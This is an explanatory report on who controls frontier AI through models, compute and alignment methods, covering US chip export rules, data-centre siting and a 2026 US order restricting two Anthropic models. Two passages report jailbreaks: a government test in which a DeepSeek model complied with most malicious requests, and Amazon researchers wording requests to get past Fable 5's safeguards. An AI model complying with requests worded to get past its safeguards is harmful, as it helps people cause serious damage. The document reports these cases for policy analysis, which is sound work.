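# Who would set the rules for frontier AI: control of models, compute and alignment methods, and proposals for shared oversight

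## How control over AI could become power to set its rules

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, agreements, company policies and technical practices that determine what the most capable artificial intelligence models may do and who may use them. Since 2023, world leaders have issued declarations on AI governance at a series of summits, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn safety practices into law. Over the same period, a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, have built the most capable models, and a partly overlapping group of companies has bought most of the chips that run them. One argument is that whoever controls the models, the chips and the methods for training a model's behaviour will decide how people use AI in practice, whatever the declarations contain.

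### Declared and operational norms

A declared norm is a rule stated in a treaty, law, declaration or set of principles. An operational norm is a rule that in practice governs what AI systems do, who may use them and on what terms. One rule can be both, as when a regulator enforces a statute. The argument concerns rules that are only one of the two.

Access to AI is an everyday example. Participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi recognised that affordable access to AI resources is important for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed the text. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit was the fourth in its series and the first in the Global South. Participants also took note of a charter on wider access,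 which they described as voluntary and non-binding.

A person in Havana who tries to open an account with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faces a different rule. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, as it stood in June 2026, lists the places where people may use the company's services, and OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts anywhere else. Four of the countries that endorsed the declaration are missing from the list: China, Cuba, Iran and Russia. OpenAI gives no reasons there, but American sanctions probably account for some of the gaps, so the company's rule may itself partly reflect government policy. The list does not breach the declaration, which promises nobody an account with any particular company. But a person in Cuba who wants to know whether she can use ChatGPT has to check OpenAI's list, because the declaration does not cover this.

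### What there is to control

Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time, so the group changes as developers release new models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" more broadly to include the robots and agents that developers build on these models. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

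Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. After training a model, a developer needs more compute for every answer the model generates for a customer.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot then recall the copies. Users can modify these open-weight models without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety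 Research Priorities* (2026) points out.

An alignment method is a technique for making a model behave as its developer intends. A developer might train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, until it helps with some requests and declines others. Some developers first write down the behaviour they want in a model specification, which a few of them call a constitution. Researchers are also looking for scalable alignment methods, which are meant to keep working when models become too advanced for people to check directly, often by using AI to supervise AI. These definitions all depend on someone's intentions but don't specify whose intentions count.

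### Four premises

A control point is a place where one party can grant, refuse or put conditions on something others need. The argument treats compute, weights and alignment methods as control points, and it needs four premises:

1. Scarcity: frontier AI depends on a few things that are hard to get.
2. Refusal: those things sit in few jurisdictions, and their holders can refuse them to others.
3. Dependence: everyone else needs them and lacks an adequate substitute.
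4. Conversion: the holders' terms of access, and the behaviour they train into models, then work as rules for the people who use the models.

If all four are true, the holders set the operational norms. That conclusion doesn't follow if any one is false, although the holders may still be rich and important.

The argument has no known originator, and its parts come from people with quite different purposes. The Trump administration put it most bluntly in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025): "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan, which researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), proposes to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world and to turn the country's present lead into "an enduring global alliance". This is mostly a claim about dependence and conversion,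 since an ecosystem can be the largest without containing the best model.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, bases its paper *2028* (May 2026) on the claim that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for developing and deploying it. In one of the two futures the company imagines, the US government tightens its controls on chip exports to China, American models run 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and most of the world adopts them. Adoption enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets norms, which further strengthens the American lead. Anthropic writes that the leading systems in this future are "shaped by democratic values" and make it harder for authoritarian states to use AI against people's rights. This is the closest the company comes to saying that trained behaviour can work as a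 rule.

In the other future, the US government takes no further action and Chinese developers stay a few months behind. China then wins customers in poorer markets with cheaper, second-tier models that run in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba, and Anthropic expects the Chinese leadership to gain significant influence over those markets. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's view that model intelligence is the most important front of the competition. If a cheap, adequate model can win influence, a government can gain some power over the rules without having the most advanced models.

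Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It competes with Chinese developers, and in the same paper it asks for tighter chip controls, action against Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and official promotion of American AI abroad. This doesn't make its reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent support, particularly for the size of the lead that Anthropic thinks American policy could secure.

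Both of those accounts make countries the winners, but Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worries more about firms. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he writes that the leading companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government action at home and internationally. They could also cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation. He attributes this power to the companies' money and knowledge. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, and the companies understand what they are building better than their regulators do. Segal presents these actions as possibilities. He thinks the United States has not settled whether firms or the state should govern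 AI, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes this whole way of thinking. It traces American chip policy to two ideas, one of them "compute governance", and objects to the narrative that the first country to reach something like human-level general AI wins everything.

### Who controls what in late 2026

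Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds a similar US share when data centres are measured by power capacity, with 67% of identified AI-oriented capacity in 2024 and a projected 73% in 2030.

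Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known frontier developers, rent most of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The company that sets the terms for a model's users is therefore often subject to the terms of the companies that supply its compute.

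Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

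Epoch AI's ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China. They also cover all AI chips, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. An owner's share of the world's AI chips is therefore only a rough guide to its share of the compute used for frontier AI.

### What would make each premise false

*Scarcity* would fail if a developer could train a frontier model on hardware that dozens of countries can buy, using methods that anyone can read. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described something close to this, saying that AI "lacks obvious inputs that could be regulated and controlled" and that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. This is now a poor description of frontier training, given who owns the chips, but it was more accurate about resources other than chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial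 Intelligence* (2024) argues for treating chips as the control point because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. By that reasoning, compute is scarce by nature, while weights and alignment methods are scarce only while their holders keep them secret.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft assumed that progress comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs, and argues that events had undermined this assumption. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agree that gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training. But larger initial runs still help, and one of the later techniques is to let the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The shift is therefore a bigger problem for rules that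 count only the FLOP in the first training run than for the claim that compute is scarce and useful.

*Refusal* depends on holders being able to withhold the goods, which they sometimes can. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and access to Anthropic's models was suspended in June 2026. But Anthropic concedes that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled chips, accessing chips remotely in other countries, and copying American models through their outputs.

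Another objection, made in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), is that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because the chain from model to compute to application to deployment crosses borders and no organisation holds all of it. That seems right, but if every link is necessary, a party that holds only one can still stop the chain. The objection does rule out one holder writing the rules alone, since a cloud company can put pressure on a developer and a government can put pressure on both.

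*Dependence* fails where people have a decent substitute or do not yet need AI. Anthropic's gloomier scenario has many substitutes. An open-weight model is an especially good one because a ministry can keep running it on its own machines without anyone's permission, though it may still want the next version. As for need, Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Segal describes the hope among middle powers (countries or blocs that host no frontier developer but have market, regional or regulatory weight) that using AI across their economies will matter as much as inventing it. He doubts they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to speed up AI development itself.

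Refusing service also reduces the dependence that lets a company set terms. Once the company cuts off a customer, that customer looks for another supplier, and the company can impose terms only on the customers who stay.

*Conversion* is the premise that market power can become something like the power to legislate. It works through two channels, and one is contracts. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, such as China, from using its services, wherever those companies operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A subsidiary in a third country can therefore lose access under a rule that its own government had no part in making. Anthropic made the change because firms from restricted regions had been gaining access through such subsidiaries, so its earlier restrictions had existed for some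 time with little effect.

The other channel is the model's trained behaviour. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested how models respond to openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. In the figures Anthropic cites, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The same request therefore gets a different result depending on who trained the model, without any legislature having voted on the difference.

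Control over AI would not become power to set its rules if users could easily undo the training, or if law reliably overrode the developer's choices. Users can undo the training of open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards. Governments have also started to try to influence model behaviour directly. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists a July 2025 executive order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observes that middle powers, as well as the two superpowers, now shape rules through technical standards, summits and specialised expertise. Any of these routes can make a declared norm operational, provided that someone with power over the developer is willing to enforce it.

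## Control over chips and data centres

Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips working together and enough electricity to run them. Companies in several countries have to cooperate to make the chips, and each company, or its government, can in principle refuse. It is less clear how well they can enforce a refusal once the chips have left the factory.

### Who can refuse at each step

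Chip production starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and the Dutch government can withhold the licence to export them. ASML still sells less advanced machines to China and has told investors that the country will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

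TSMC, a Taiwanese company, then makes most of the advanced chips from other companies' designs. The United States regulates foreign companies like TSMC through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the checks that chip factories, and the firms that package and test chips, must make. The bureau presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 it made this harder to show. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers in some countries, including Israel, no longer qualify for one of the easier ways to show this. A factory in Taiwan may now need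 an American licence to send chips to the Israeli company that designed them.

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that other companies buy, and both need the bureau's permission to sell advanced ones to China. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States added this memory to its export controls in December 2024 as part of a package of rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

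At the end of the chain, a data-centre operator can refuse a customer, and the host country can refuse the operator a permit or a grid connection. If ASML withholds a machine, its customer makes fewer chips some years later, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a developer the same day.

### Why researchers called compute governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. Large training runs are detectable, because thousands of chips in one data centre draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Compute is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. Production is concentrated, with a few companies dominating design, lithography and fabrication.

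They proposed three uses for these properties. Governments could monitor who might be training what, for example by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could allocate compute by subsidising beneficial research, spreading chips among countries, changing the overall pace of AI progress or pooling chips in a joint project. They could also enforce rules through the hardware by limiting how many chips a developer can network together, building chips that can be restricted remotely, or requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start.

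The nineteen co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of these measures, if any, were desirable. They warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they wanted to exempt small-scale computing. The concentration of power matters most here, because a government that can switch off chips to enforce a safety rule can also do so to enforce any other rule.

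### What a regulator could learn about one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words into which developers split text. A standard approximation gives the compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
= 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³)
= 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The factor of 6 comes from the operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

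This model would exceed the EU's legal threshold for training compute but not California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it gives the developers of such models extra duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the compute that the developer uses for later fine-tuning.

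If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ and finish the run in nine million seconds, or about 104 days. A regulator could find records of the chip purchase and see the electricity use. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 newer Nvidia chips on just over 200 megawatts by December 2025. At that ratio, the 10,000 chips would need about 20 megawatts for three and a half months, which a grid operator would notice but is a tenth of what Abilene was using.

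An inspector who knew only the type and number of chips and the dates could also calculate a ceiling. Chips of this kind can in theory reach about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could have done at most 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 104 days. If the developer used no other cluster, the inspector could conclude that the model was below California's line without seeing any code. But some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. That would raise the ceiling to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the line, so the inspector couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it.

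The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is even harder to check from outside. The same chips could have spent those 104 days answering customers' questions or training ten smaller models, with much the same electricity bill. The regulator needs the developer's records to know that training a single model exceeded the threshold. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. They are right about a cluster's capacity but too optimistic about verifying how it was used.

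### How a chip export licence works

American export controls don't depend on knowing what happened in a training run. They depend on who receives the chips and, since 19 November 2026, on who rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the rule that made the change. Suppose a supplier wants to send 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia:

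1. The supplier classifies the product. Advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, have their own entries on the American control list, and the H200 is covered.
2. It checks the destination. Malaysia now requires a licence, as do Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to prohibited users. If the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, the supplier could skip this licence and send the bureau monthly reports instead.
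3. It checks who will use the chips. Wherever the data centre is, the supplier needs a licence if it knows that companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, will get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so renting all 2,000 to a Chinese company would far exceed it.
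4. It applies to the bureau, which reviews applications under the data-centre rule case by case. The bureau can refuse, or approve the sale with conditions.
5. The duty continues after delivery. If the data centre later starts renting compute above the limit to Chinese companies, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

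### What cloud providers have to ask their customers

Before this rule, the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

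A data centre must now find out whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. Its chip supplier must obtain and keep records of these checks. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule also covers a permitted customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so checking only the immediate customer isn't enough. American operators get no exemption for their data centres abroad. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and the supplier must report these arrangements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027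 to get a licence.

The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take almost four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model, and about 13 months just to reach the EU's 10²⁵ line. A customer might try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. The bureau counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, but each operator sees only its own part. A more ordinary problem is a customer that lies about its owners. Detecting this depends on how closely a private company wants to examine a paying customer.

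The bureau may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over rented compute, apparently because it believed it needed such a law. Congress has not passed the bill. The bureau says its older rules already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims about past deals contestable.

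### American policy on chip sales to China

The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, with several reversals. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% fee for the US government. A January 2026 rule then ended the presumption that such licences would be denied and introduced case-by-case review. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

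On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records showing how the bureau had used this discretion. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If the approved chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and could all work together, which no real cluster of that size does, they would finish the example training run in a little over a day.

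Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received permission to buy 272,000 of the chips between them. The Pentagon now lists these companies as linked to China's military, as the committee stressed, but Eastland and Ford found in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when the bureau approved the sales. Nvidia told Eastland and Ford that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

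Few of the chips seem to have reached China at first. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May 2026, and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason. As of December 2026, Nvidia is withholding chips that the US government had permitted it to sell.

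Congress may soon make the policy harder to reverse. By early December, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, although none was yet law. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over an administration's changes to the export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of their advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China.

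### Pax Silica

The United States needs other governments to refuse exports as well, because it doesn't control every step of the supply chain. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that sign a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The early signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in January and February 2026. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, took part in the launch but did not sign at the time.

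Signatories promise to cooperate, but the declaration neither legally binds them to refuse a sale nor guarantees them chips. Membership did not protect them from the November rule. Singapore is one of the five countries the bureau singled out for diversion risk, the UAE needs licences except for deals among a few preapproved companies, and the new limits on chip designers affect Israel. The Match Act also suggests that many in Congress don't expect voluntary cooperation to be enough.

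### The Carnegie paper on where data centres go

A country that makes no chips can still host data centres that use them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that host countries can tax compute, control who has access to it and regulate its use, and that democracies should therefore build data centres as a coalition.

They start from a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but smaller than the sites where developers now train frontier models. The model estimates the centre's value over twelve years in each of ten countries, from the cost of equipment, construction, electricity and staff, the tax system, the expected revenue and the time it takes to start operating. Much of the relevant data is confidential, and the researchers put more weight on the trends than on any single figure. For an American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, they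 estimate these losses:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is so expensive because the centre would initially bring in nearly $200 million a month. Cheap land and labour matter little, since computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the upfront cost and its price is similar everywhere. The UAE is the fastest of the ten countries, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips. The United States takes 24 months, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The UAE also ranks first for overall value, with the United States second. But a year's delay would put the United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and a long war in the Gulf would put the UAE sixth.

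They therefore conclude that governments should speed up projects rather than subsidise them. They recommend fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid, reforms to the grid connection queue, and clean on-site power until a connection is ready. They also recommend that democracies fast-track each other's investments, build up supplies of critical minerals, research safety and security together, and agree common standards for transparency and incident reporting. The researchers say they want to shift relative progress towards democracies without accelerating progress overall.

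The model is good evidence about where companies will want to build. It is much weaker evidence about whether hosts gain influence over the rules, and some of its results suggest they don't. The UAE's advantage over the United States is worth only 3.5% of the data centre's value, while a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5%. When locations are this close in value, a company can build elsewhere if a government demands too much. The host has more influence once the data centre is built because, as the researchers say, it is easier to regulate a company with capital in the country than one that serves it from abroad. But operators replace their chips every three to six years, and the top-ranked country still needs American permission to import new ones.

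Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated. But they compare a bloc of countries that host data centres to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think even a single-digit percentage of world compute could give the bloc leverage if its members could credibly threaten to take it offline. The comparison is weaker because the hosts don't also make the chips.

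### How much gets past the controls

Smuggling is the most obvious way around a refusal. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips for diversion. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Supporters of the controls cite such cases as a reason to track chips, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its location technology. Tracking would help with chips that go missing, but it would not stop someone in China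 from remotely using a chip that stays in Malaysia. Preventing that depends on effective customer checks.

Chinese manufacturers could make smuggling unnecessary. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, a protected home market in which to grow and improve. This is plausible over a decade, but current output is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips was 1–4% of American production in 2025, and they expect only 1–2% in 2026. They also estimate that China has 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. China could hardly have built that share from its own production, so it probably still relies heavily on foreign chips, and refusing to sell them still sets it back.

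China has the advantage in electricity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and the Carnegie researchers think it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. American companies can get chips but have to wait for grid connections. If Chinese factories could make enough chips, little else would limit China's computing capacity.

More efficient training is a bigger problem for the legal thresholds than for the export controls. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a quarter, a developer can match the example model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold, so the law would no longer presume that the equally capable model poses a systemic risk. Sastry and colleagues listed this among the limits of their approach, along with small specialised models that are dangerous despite using little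 compute. They proposed revising the controls periodically and noted an emerging move towards measuring what models can do directly. Defenders of chip controls usually argue that better methods help everyone, so whoever has the most chips can use the same methods and stay ahead. This argument supports keeping a lead in compute, but it doesn't help a regulator who is worried about what a model can do in absolute terms.

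Developers also use a growing share of their compute to run models, as techniques that let a model work longer on an answer become more important. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. The example model will therefore have used as much compute in operation as in training once it has generated 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model. Chip controls still apply, because running a model also requires chips. In that respect the shift gives the holders of compute more power, since a developer still depends on them after training ends.

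But it is harder to deny a company the compute to run a model than the compute to train one. At the speed assumed above, which is generous for this kind of work, a Chinese company could generate about 32 billion tokens a day with the example model on the 750 chips it can rent without triggering the data-centre rule. It could double that by renting another 750 from an unconnected data centre, because chips that answer separate questions don't need to work together.

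## Control over access to the models

Few users of frontier models own the chips the models run on. Any company that handles a user's request can refuse it, and a government with power over that company can block it. In June 2026, a US order to one company left users worldwide without two models for almost three weeks.

### How a model reaches its users

The most direct way to use a model is through the developer's own service. People use an app such as ChatGPT, and businesses connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can close an account, exclude a country or retire the model for everyone, and customers who lose access keep only the answers they have already received.

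Many businesses buy access from a cloud company rather than from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and other firms build products on top of these services. The cloud company, like the developer, can refuse a customer. If the developer withdraws a model, everyone further down the chain loses it, including people who have never dealt with the developer and may not know which model they were using.

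Users who have downloaded a model's weights can lose access only to future versions. Many organisations can obtain the hardware to run their copy. At one byte per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier training example takes up 400 gigabytes. Three of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold it, and a single server usually contains eight.

### The June 2026 directive

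On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government a powerful new model before release, for a review of up to 30 days. Reviewers look mainly at what the model could do in a cyberattack. A 2026 legal commentary published by Mondaq notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and that the government had not yet published its definitions or procedures.

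A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic had warned that without safeguards, Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage", according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Before the release, the company had given the US government a preview and worked with government testers on the safeguards.

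On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties.

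The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Mondaq commentary. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he didn't elaborate. Fable 5, the version with the stronger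 safeguards, remained unavailable.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers of the cloud companies had to wait longer. In July only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, although the formal licence requirement no longer applied. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners to give access.

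### The legal grounds

Export law mainly covers things that move from one country to another. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that frontier developers such as Anthropic usually keep their weights on American servers, so users abroad get access to the model rather than a copy of it. Lutnick needed an unusual reading of the law to control that access.

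In a 2026 analysis republished by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two grounds he gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security notify a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The bureau had already sent Nvidia such letters about its chips.

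Mayer Brown finds both grounds novel in this setting. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The bureau had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick demanded a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence.

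An older legal principle, the "deemed export" rule, explains how the order reached people inside the United States. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States. But the rule applies only if access to a model counts as a release of technology.

The courts may never settle whether it does. On 23 June Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The department lifted the controls a week later. That gave Legion most of what it wanted and left a judge with less reason to rule on the department's powers.

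### The disputed trigger

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. By most accounts, researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to senior officials. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and sells Anthropic's models.

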